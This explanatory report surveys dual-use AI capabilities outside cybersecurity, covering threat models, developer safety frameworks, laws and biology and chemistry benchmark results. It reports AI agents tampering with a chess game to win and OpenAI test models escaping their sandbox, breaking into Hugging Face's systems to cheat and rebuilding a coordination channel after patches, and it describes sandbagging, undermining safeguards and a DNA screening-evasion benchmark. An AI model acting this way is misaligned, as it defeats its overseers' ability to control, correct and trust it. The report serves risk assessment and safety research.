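# Dual-use capabilities of AI beyond cybersecurity: which domains carry misuse and loss-of-control risk

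## What makes an AI capability dual-use, and when is it dangerous?

A dual-use capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is one that has legitimate uses but could also contribute to serious harm. The best-known examples come from computer security, where a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who fixes them. Companies and governments also monitor models' knowledge of biology, chemistry, and radiological and nuclear materials, as well as their ability to design biological molecules, manipulate people, plan and act on their own, and do AI research.

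Harm could come from misuse, in which a person causes it deliberately with a model's help, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. A capability does not necessarily lead to either, because much of the danger depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they still face.

### Dual use before AI

Export officials have long applied the term "dual-use" to goods. EUR-Lex's summary of EU law, *dual use export controls*, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Exporters need a licence for anything on a long list that includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and marine equipment. Because new inventions may not be on the list yet, an unlisted item also needs a licence if it is meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons,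 or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The same unlisted machine may therefore need a licence for one buyer but not for another.

In the life sciences, knowledge is often the thing that spreads. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual use research as legitimate research whose results people could put to good or harmful use. Much of biology fits that description, so the policy marked out a much smaller class, "dual use research of concern", which experts could reasonably expect to yield something a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy defined "reasonably" as requiring a non-trivial likelihood, which excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. Oversight was mandatory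 for this class only when a project involved a listed agent or toxin and was likely to produce one of nine listed outcomes.

In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced those rules and moved from a list-based approach to a risk-based one that covers any biological agent. It bars federal money for research that would make an agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. Researchers may still build computational models, and even use them to design novel biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent physically, and in effect leaves the design stage to an interagency group that will monitor how biology and AI are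 combined.

### Treaties that forbid purposes

States faced the same problem decades earlier when they negotiated weapons treaties, and they took a more radical approach. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Without naming any organism, its first article forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*.

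The Chemical Weapons Convention works the same way. Under Article II, every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity.

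The convention lists chemicals in schedules, but these exist for verification, since inspectors have to know what to count. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical that appears in no schedule is still a weapon if someone intends it as one. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives the example of an unscheduled chemical, widely used in industry around the world, that attackers have recently used as a weapon.

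A ban on purposes does not go out of date, because it covers agents that nobody has yet invented. But intentions cannot be seen, so the treaties partly compensate by treating type and quantity as evidence. A stock far larger than any peaceful use requires, for example, calls for an explanation. An AI model's answer leaves no such evidence, because the amount of text does not indicate its purpose and a vaccine researcher may type exactly the same question as an attacker. AI developers therefore cannot simply borrow the treaty rule, and have to estimate before release what many different users would do with a capability.

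### Who acts: the person or the system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists biological and chemical risks and the manipulation of people under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Misuse involves a person who intends harm and uses the model to help cause it, whereas in loss of control the system's own actions can cause harm even if no human intends it.

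A model can pose a risk of misuse or of loss of control without posing both. Carter Musheno makes this point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user, while a disobedient one may break a rule only because it was trying to be helpful, and do no great harm.

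*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, reserves the term "loss of control" for situations in which humans cannot reliably adjust a system's behaviour through oversight, correction or shutdown, which could result in large-scale harm. It distinguishes these situations from single episodes of misbehaviour in a laboratory. For example, in 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues told AI agents to win against a chess program, and losing agents tampered with the game to force a win. This is evidence of a tendency to cheat, but the researchers did not lose control of the agents.

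In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as an early example of loss of control. Whether it meets the stricter definition depends on how well OpenAI could still correct its systems. At least one correction was not reliable. According to a timeline Musheno cites, the company had noticed related misbehaviour weeks earlier, patched the weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their coordination channel.

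### Capability, propensity and access

Three properties help explain such cases. Capability is what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get its best performance, an effort they call elicitation. Propensity is what the model tends to do without being pushed. Access covers who can use the model, with which safeguards, and what the model itself can reach, such as a network or a laboratory robot.

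Misuse requires a capable model and a malicious person with access to it. The model's propensities matter here mainly because a model that tends to refuse harmful requests is harder to exploit. In loss of control, the model's own propensity takes the place of human malice. *SysAdmin* holds that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

Access can change while the model stays the same. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and work without oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. A capability now available only behind a company's filters may therefore be available without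 them in about a year.

The same document reports that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse. These scores measure capability under test conditions, but danger also depends on propensity and access. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) objects that many evaluations report performance figures without connecting them to loss-of-control risk. It sets out three questions for any test: whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity), whether it covers the whole of that ability (content validity), and whether its results hold outside the test (external validity). A multiple-choice microbiology exam could pass the first check as a test of textbook knowledge and fail the other two as a test of laboratory skill, because it involves no laboratory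 work.

Results most often need careful interpretation at the last check, because a model that helps people write a procedure may not help them carry it out. Musheno cites a study in which a model greatly improved the laboratory protocols that non-experts wrote, and a separate laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed multistage work.

### From a capability to a harm

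Analysts get from a score to a risk by writing a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would make a difference. For misuse, the steps are much the same in every field. An actor must intend the harm. They must also lack some knowledge, or the model has nothing to add. They then need to obtain materials and equipment and carry out the work, often through many stages and repeated failures. Finally, the result must reach a scale at which it does serious damage.

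All the steps have to succeed, so their chances multiply. As a purely illustrative example, a project with four hurdles and an even chance of clearing each succeeds one time in sixteen. If a model removes one hurdle by supplying missing knowledge, the chance rises to one in eight, so seven attempts in eight still fail. If missing knowledge were the only hurdle, the same help would raise the chance from one half to certainty. The effect of the same model therefore depends on what other hurdles the project faces.

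CSIS compares this to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be. The ladder represents the actor's resources, such as expertise, money, staff, materials and infrastructure. Most actors already have some of these, and AI can add rungs by supplying information, writing code, planning or troubleshooting. The distance to harm is the gap between the top rung and the gate. AI assistance can leave part of that gap open. For example, a model may write propaganda without providing an audience that trusts it, or explain uranium enrichment without providing centrifuges.

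On this account, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. Musheno recommends that evaluators report which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability also strengthens defence. In practice, no amount of extra knowledge makes up for a material that an actor cannot get, so the ladder comparison is flawed in making the rungs look interchangeable.

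### The same answer in four pairs of hands

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. Uplift is the measured difference in people's performance with and without AI. Both depend on the actor, and analysts usually distinguish novices, trained individuals, well-resourced teams and states.

Growing protein crystals, a harmless laboratory skill, shows why. Biologists often work out a protein's shape by growing it into a crystal and studying the crystal with X-rays. Growing good crystals is legal and useful, but notoriously hard to get right. Suppose someone asks a model why their samples keep turning cloudy, and it replies that the protein is probably coming out of solution too fast, so a lower concentration might help.

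An AI model's answer helps most when the person asking has nearly everything else they need. For example, if the question is how to crystallise a protein, a novice at home with no purified protein or microscope can't use the answer. A graduate student with a bench, a stock of protein and an absent supervisor may save a month. An established crystallography team already knows the answer and has a robot that tries hundreds of conditions overnight. A state with a national X-ray facility and permanent staff also gains nothing from the answer, though it might gain from a model that could plan and run a whole programme of experiments.

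The size of each group matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the answer raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from 1% to 2% and that of 50 students from 30% to 60%, but leaves 20 experts at 95%. The novices would produce ten extra crystals, the students fifteen and the experts none. Although both rates double, each student gains thirty times as much as each novice. The novices still produce two-fifths of the extra crystals because there are so many of them. For a weapon, one would also have to multiply by the small share of each group that would ever attempt it, which is much harder to estimate than a success rate.

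The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Musheno doubts that a malicious novice will soon be able to manufacture such a weapon, and expects AI to be more help to a well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider. These positions are compatible, because the developers' finding reflects the limits of their tests, while Musheno's doubt rests on the physical work that remains after the model has answered. But they suggest aiming safeguards at different people, and a filter that stops a novice may do little to stop a professional with a plausible reason to ask.

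Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. CSIS compares a model with the tools an actor already has, which can include last year's models. Each release may add very little risk over its immediate predecessor, even if ten releases together add a great deal. Comparing the newest model with a library and a search engine instead attributes the risk added by all the earlier models to the newest one. A developer deciding on one release has reason to prefer the more recent baseline, while a government assessing how exposed the public has become needs the older one.

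## Which capabilities do companies and governments single out, and why?

AI developers choose which dangerous capabilities to test their models for. They publish that choice in a safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities, sets the levels at which stronger protection begins and describes the response. The European Union, California and New York have since written lists into their own rules. Every list includes biological weapons. Manipulation, nuclear weapons and automated AI research each appear on only some lists, largely because companies and lawmakers use different criteria for including a risk. Most lists also include cybersecurity, which is outside the scope of this report.

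### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the most explicit entry rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
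- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

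The "net new" criterion covers who can do something and at what cost, as well as whether anyone can do it at all. States built biological weapons long before AI could help, but the domain still qualifies because OpenAI is concerned that people with only basic training might now be able to build them. Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps it from rising with each model release.

Apart from cybersecurity, two domains currently meet all five criteria for OpenAI's Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself. For each category, OpenAI writes a threat model, sets two capability thresholds, tests every major release and prepares safeguards in advance.

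Five more capabilities sit on a second list of Research Categories:

- long-range autonomy, in which a model carries out a long series of harmful actions with no human directing it
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than it would in real use
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code
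- nuclear and radiological capability

OpenAI gives two reasons for keeping a capability in this group. Some capabilities need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the protections OpenAI relies on in its tracked domains. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for all five and to publish summaries where feasible, but it sets no High or Critical threshold for any.

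### Google DeepMind's paths to severe harm

Google DeepMind chooses which capabilities to track by starting from the harms a model could cause. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff gather possible risks from internal taxonomies, their own expertise and outside research, and judge which could become severe. They then identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause each severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities it would need. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a threshold of severe risk. Evaluators build early-warning tests around the same scenarios to estimate how close a model is to that level.

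The threshold works only if the set contains exactly the abilities the path requires. If the set included an extra ability, a model could cause the harm while staying below the threshold, and if it left out a required one, harmless models would cross it.

One of the company's lower thresholds, a Tracked Capability Level for significant but less than severe risk, covers models that might undermine human control. It combines situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which a model runs, with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. Both matter because overseers would probably catch a model that understood its situation but could not hide what it was doing, while a model with some ability to hide but no understanding of its situation would not know what to hide from.

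If a model reaches none of these levels, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities that the harmful scenarios require. That conclusion could be wrong if the company has missed a path to harm, because it would have no threshold or test for that path. The company says it keeps looking for new domains. The framework also covers only models that "display significant generality", so a specialised protein-design tool could fall outside it, however capable.

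OpenAI's first criterion, a plausible causal path, resembles Google DeepMind's starting point. Unlike OpenAI, however, Google DeepMind does not require a mature test before it lists a domain. It has a threshold for harmful manipulation even though it describes research on the subject as nascent and the threshold as exploratory.

### Six lists compared

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names four thresholds in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The policy gives neither entry criteria nor a general method for selecting capabilities. The company says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it leaves the criteria for choosing those risks to the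 Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

Legislators start by defining harm. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk through large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which names the risk categories they must always assess. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it, or evading its developer's control. New York's legislature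 first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amended it to align its definition with California's.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
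| Manipulation | No | No | Yes, exploratory | Yes | No | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Tracked | Yes | Within loss of control | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes, as misalignment in high-stakes settings | Research, under several headings | Yes, as stealth and situational awareness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that counts | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe" or "significant", with no figure | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident | As in California |

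The law can require a company to address a domain that its voluntary policy leaves out, even if the company's column has a "no" for that domain. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian law and the EU Code. It covers manipulation and all four kinds of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threat. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

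OpenAI uses two very different definitions of severe harm. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed the threshold of 50 in its legal framework but fall well short of the thousands in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the voluntary threshold high so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work addresses smaller harms. Anthropic's threshold is higher still, since for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

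### Manipulation leaves one list and joins another

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but it did not say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on standards and state laws for tracing the origin of digital content. OpenAI said it would still ban the use of its products to manipulate political views and would continue to investigate influence operations.

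Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. It applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the threshold puts into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

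The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI was judging persuasion as a broad social problem, much of which involves no mass casualties or huge losses. Google DeepMind set a threshold only for the part that might involve them. The two companies disagree about whether that risk is credible enough to justify testing models before release.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of the law. Its legal framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. The framework describes three tiers of rising capability for CBRN threats and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand.

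### From self-copying models to models inside the laboratory

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it prompts further tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not by itself raise the required level of protection. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at that level did not call for the higher standard.

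In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and development. It reasoned that AI that speeds up AI research could produce rapid and unpredictable advances, perhaps faster than the company could evaluate them, and could give early warning of similar automation in other fields. Six months later, OpenAI made a comparable change, splitting its old "model autonomy" category into three parts and tracking only self-improvement. It moved the other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to its Research Categories because their threat models were not yet mature enough for the closer scrutiny that tracking brings.

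Anthropic's current policy no longer has a separate threshold for replication. It now treats misalignment, a mismatch between an AI system's goals and those its developers intended, as the risk that a widely trusted system with access to sensitive assets might commit sabotage. In the near term, Anthropic worries most about systems used inside AI companies, which could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision also combined misalignment and AI research into a single domain. The automation of AI research has become a central concern at all three companies, while self-replication across the internet is no longer a main trigger for safeguards. This does not show that replication is harmless, because Anthropic's reason for dropping its threshold applied only to the modest level of ability it had originally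 chosen.

OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological capability from its tracked categories in April 2025. The company acknowledged that basic information about weapon design is public, but pointed out that a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It continued to train its models to refuse dangerous nuclear and radiological requests, and said it would consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

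When Google DeepMind introduced its Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, it kept its list of domains much the same but began to look for lesser harms within two of them. Flynn and colleagues say the purpose is to spot less extreme risks sooner. The framework now covers, for example, a chemical attack with significant but not severe consequences.

### Grave risks that are hard to test

A company has a practical reason to insist that thresholds be measurable. Without a test, staff have no agreed way to tell when the safeguards tied to a threshold should begin. But how hard a risk is to test for doesn't affect how much damage it could do, so a rule that requires good tests may leave out some of the worst risks.

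Nuclear capability is the obvious candidate, although it is a mixed case. The physical obstacles that OpenAI lists are reasons to think the harm unlikely, and they would be reasons not to single out the domain even if testing were easy. The secrecy of the subject suggests only that OpenAI cannot assess it alone. A government laboratory with cleared staff could run tests that a company cannot, so the right response to the secrecy may be to have such a laboratory do the testing.

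Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing, is a harder case because the better a model is at it, the less its test results reveal. A strict requirement that tracked capabilities be measurable would therefore leave out the models that are best at it.

OpenAI pairs each of its Research Categories with a possible response. If evaluators suspect sandbagging, they should find a way to draw out the model's real performance or assume a cautious upper limit. If a model reaches a High or Critical threshold in any tracked domain, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. The case for those safeguards must hold up against any ability to undermine them that the model has shown in testing. These requirements are substantial, but a model with unusual autonomy would not trigger the misalignment report unless it also had at least a High rating in a tracked domain.

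In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models behaved in ways that resembled undermining safeguards, a capability the company had not yet moved to its tracked list. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current framework provides. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it plans to revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together.

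Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers instead make a strong case that their systems are safe. This lets a risk stay on the list without a settled test. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback: developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

Ease of measurement still affects what Anthropic chooses to evaluate. Its threshold for automated research could apply to any field where fast progress might threaten international security, and the policy gives energy, robotics and weapons development as examples. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. Anthropic reworded even this narrower threshold in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

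Another answer is to reverse the burden of proof. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness applies once the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold on the same grounds, without direct evidence that they had. Under this rule, weak tests lead to more caution. But the rule helps only in domains that already have a threshold, so it does not cover risks that a company left off its list because the tests were weak.

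### Harm that arrives slowly

The criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" excludes only harm that is both gradual and remediable, so slow harm can qualify if it is irremediable. AI self-improvement qualified on that ground. OpenAI describes its danger as an acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and potentially irremediable, a description that doesn't require the damage to be immediate.

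That exclusion is reasonable if someone notices the harm and acts. Society has time to respond to a slow problem, and a developer that delays a useful model to prevent one may do more harm than it avoids. But the response may not come, because gradual harm is often hard to trace to a cause, and many small losses may never prompt the action that one disaster would.

The numerical definitions of harm make this worse. Suppose a model helps criminals commit 100,000 frauds of $20,000 each. The total loss of $2 billion is twice California's threshold, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it because no single incident comes near $1 billion. The total is also far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition. The EU's definition has no fixed figure and no single-incident rule, which leaves more room for harm that builds up over many incidents.

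Google DeepMind keeps manipulation on its list and tests for it, but takes speed into account later, when deciding how much security to require. It accepts that manipulation would do damage more slowly than other threats and that society has workable defences against it, and sees these as reasons not to require very costly security for a model with this capability. OpenAI concludes from similar facts that the problem belongs mainly outside its framework. Anthropic also leaves manipulation out of its thresholds, and says more generally that its usage rules and its research on social effects address non-catastrophic risks.

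Google DeepMind's arrangement seems better for a poorly understood risk, because testing requires fewer resources than the strictest security and could show whether stricter measures are needed. OpenAI's preference for monitoring is also reasonable, since an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and coordination that testing the model alone cannot reproduce. However, developers can monitor a model only while they run it on their own systems, so developers of open-weight models have to rely on tests done before release.

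## How much do AI models know about biology and chemistry?

The strongest AI models now outscore specialists with PhDs on most of the biology tests that developers use to judge the risk of misuse. These tests cover recalling facts, working out why an experiment failed, writing instructions that someone could follow, and doing the computer-based part of a project unaided. Evaluators began with factual recall and moved towards unaided project work as models mastered the simpler tests.

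### Multiple-choice knowledge

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run because a computer can mark thousands of answers at once. The best known in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions measure hazardous knowledge indirectly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answered 84.8% of 400 WMDP questions correctly, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. A high score also does not show that the model could produce the answers without a list of options, since recognising the right option is easier.

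LAB-Bench, another mainly multiple-choice test, is closer to a biologist's daily work. It covers tasks such as interpreting figures and finding mistakes in protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. Each question in its ProtocolQA section is based on a common published protocol with a serious error added. The model is given a description of the result and must say how to fix the procedure.

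OpenAI made 108 of these questions harder by removing the answer options, and had 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience take the test. It uses the score of the 80th-percentile expert, 54%, as its warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%, so a good bench scientist can still beat a leading model at repairing a protocol when there are no answers to choose from. This is the only one of OpenAI's four tests of potential help to novices on which Astra stays below the warning level.

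### Diagnosing a failed experiment

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to test troubleshooting. Much of what virologists know is tacit, learned at the bench and seldom written down. Each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

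The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. Models had passed that average by the end of 2024 and have improved fairly steadily since. In the table below, the scores up to 2025 come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker, and the later scores come from SecureBio's own tests, so the settings may not match exactly.

| Model | Date of release or test | VCT score |
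|---|---|---|
| Human experts, average | – | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% in OpenAI's own run of the test, or 63.11% after an adjustment for refusals. Developers train models to decline some dangerous questions, so a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. Evaluators can mark a refusal as wrong, mark it as right, or leave the question out (as SecureBio did for the 57.8%). For its adjusted scores, OpenAI marks refusals as right, which gives a cautious upper limit.

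Counting refusals as correct can decide whether a model passes. OpenAI also uses 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on them, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rises to 90.00% if refusals count as correct. The difference comes from 16 questions that the model did not fully answer, so the test measures Astra's safety training more than its knowledge.

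### Open questions and written protocols

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, writes its own private tests, which provide much of the published evidence on chemistry. OpenAI concentrates on biology because it considers the potential harm greater, and uses its biology results to judge the whole biological and chemical category.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Its two main question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each contain more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Specialists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below the specialists in biology. They passed the specialists in early 2024 and by 2025 scored about 60% above them, which works out to a score of roughly 61%. The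 models' chemistry scores rose later but were catching up quickly.

On the troubleshooting questions in these sets, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. This isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's ProtocolQA result, which seems to conflict with it. OpenAI used different questions and set its warning level at the score of an expert near the top of the group, which is harder to beat than a typical specialist's score.

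AISI also had models write complete protocols for dual-use biology procedures, a task that takes a human expert several hours. Two grading models scored each protocol's feasibility from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant that the protocol lacked at least one essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then carried out some of them in a laboratory to check the feasibility scores.

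That check matters because automatic graders can be inaccurate. In a study for the research institute RAND, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a model could give relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures. But they wanted a more rigorous study of their grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions about it. AISI also says it has not finished checking its graders.

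Text alone may not help a novice who cannot tell what has gone wrong in a lab dish. AISI therefore wrote questions that pair a photograph with a request a novice might make, such as one about contamination or an instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions. Models gave much worse advice than a PhD student until mid-2025, when some first outscored the experts.

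### Computer tasks done by agents

Biologists do much of their work on a computer before they start in the lab. Evaluators test how well a model can do this work by giving it software tools and letting it work through a task step by step as an agent. In AISI's tests, agents could find DNA sequences in online databases when given general instructions, but they struggled to design a whole plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. One common failure was joining the pieces in the wrong order.

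*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could manufacture and that would join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get a sequence past suppliers' checks for dangerous orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. A program scores the results and gives partial credit, with a maximum score of 1.

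The human comparison group was made up of biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and no help from AI.

| Task | Human experts, average | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

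These scores exclude refusals, which were frequent on the first two tasks. Only four of the eight models attempted Screening Evasion often enough to get a score, and the model with a perfect score in Fragment Design refused that task more than half the time.

Every model that received a score beat the median expert, but the experts' scores varied widely. In Fragment Design, a model that scored 0.75 ranked above only seven of the twelve experts. The other five therefore scored about 0.75 or more, and since the experts averaged just 0.33, the seven must have scored close to zero.

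Programming explains part of this. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before marking, but still found larger coding errors in several submissions. A biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated design tool, without writing a program. The comparison therefore shows that agents beat biologists at biology done in Python, but not that they are better biologists overall.

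Models did worst on Screening Evasion, for which no published method exists. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that this task may be the most relevant to security, because it depends more on biological creativity than on code. Models have since improved at it, or at least at a newer version called Advanced Screening Evasion. On that version, a variant of GPT-6 Astra without trained refusals scored 0.728, and the equivalent variant of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.726. SecureBio's reviewers doubted that Astra's best answer would be practical to carry out.

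SecureBio's other main agent test, ABLE, covers the use of specialised biological AI tools. Its nine tasks follow a protein-design project from overall planning to choosing the best candidates, and SecureBio has expert baselines for three of them. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reported that agents used the design tools effectively but were inconsistent at applying their knowledge across several steps. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning.

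### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

Developers can also give outside evaluators access to a model before release. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts on the VCT and on three other written SecureBio tests, which cover molecular biology, human pathogens and knowledge that only a few specialists have.

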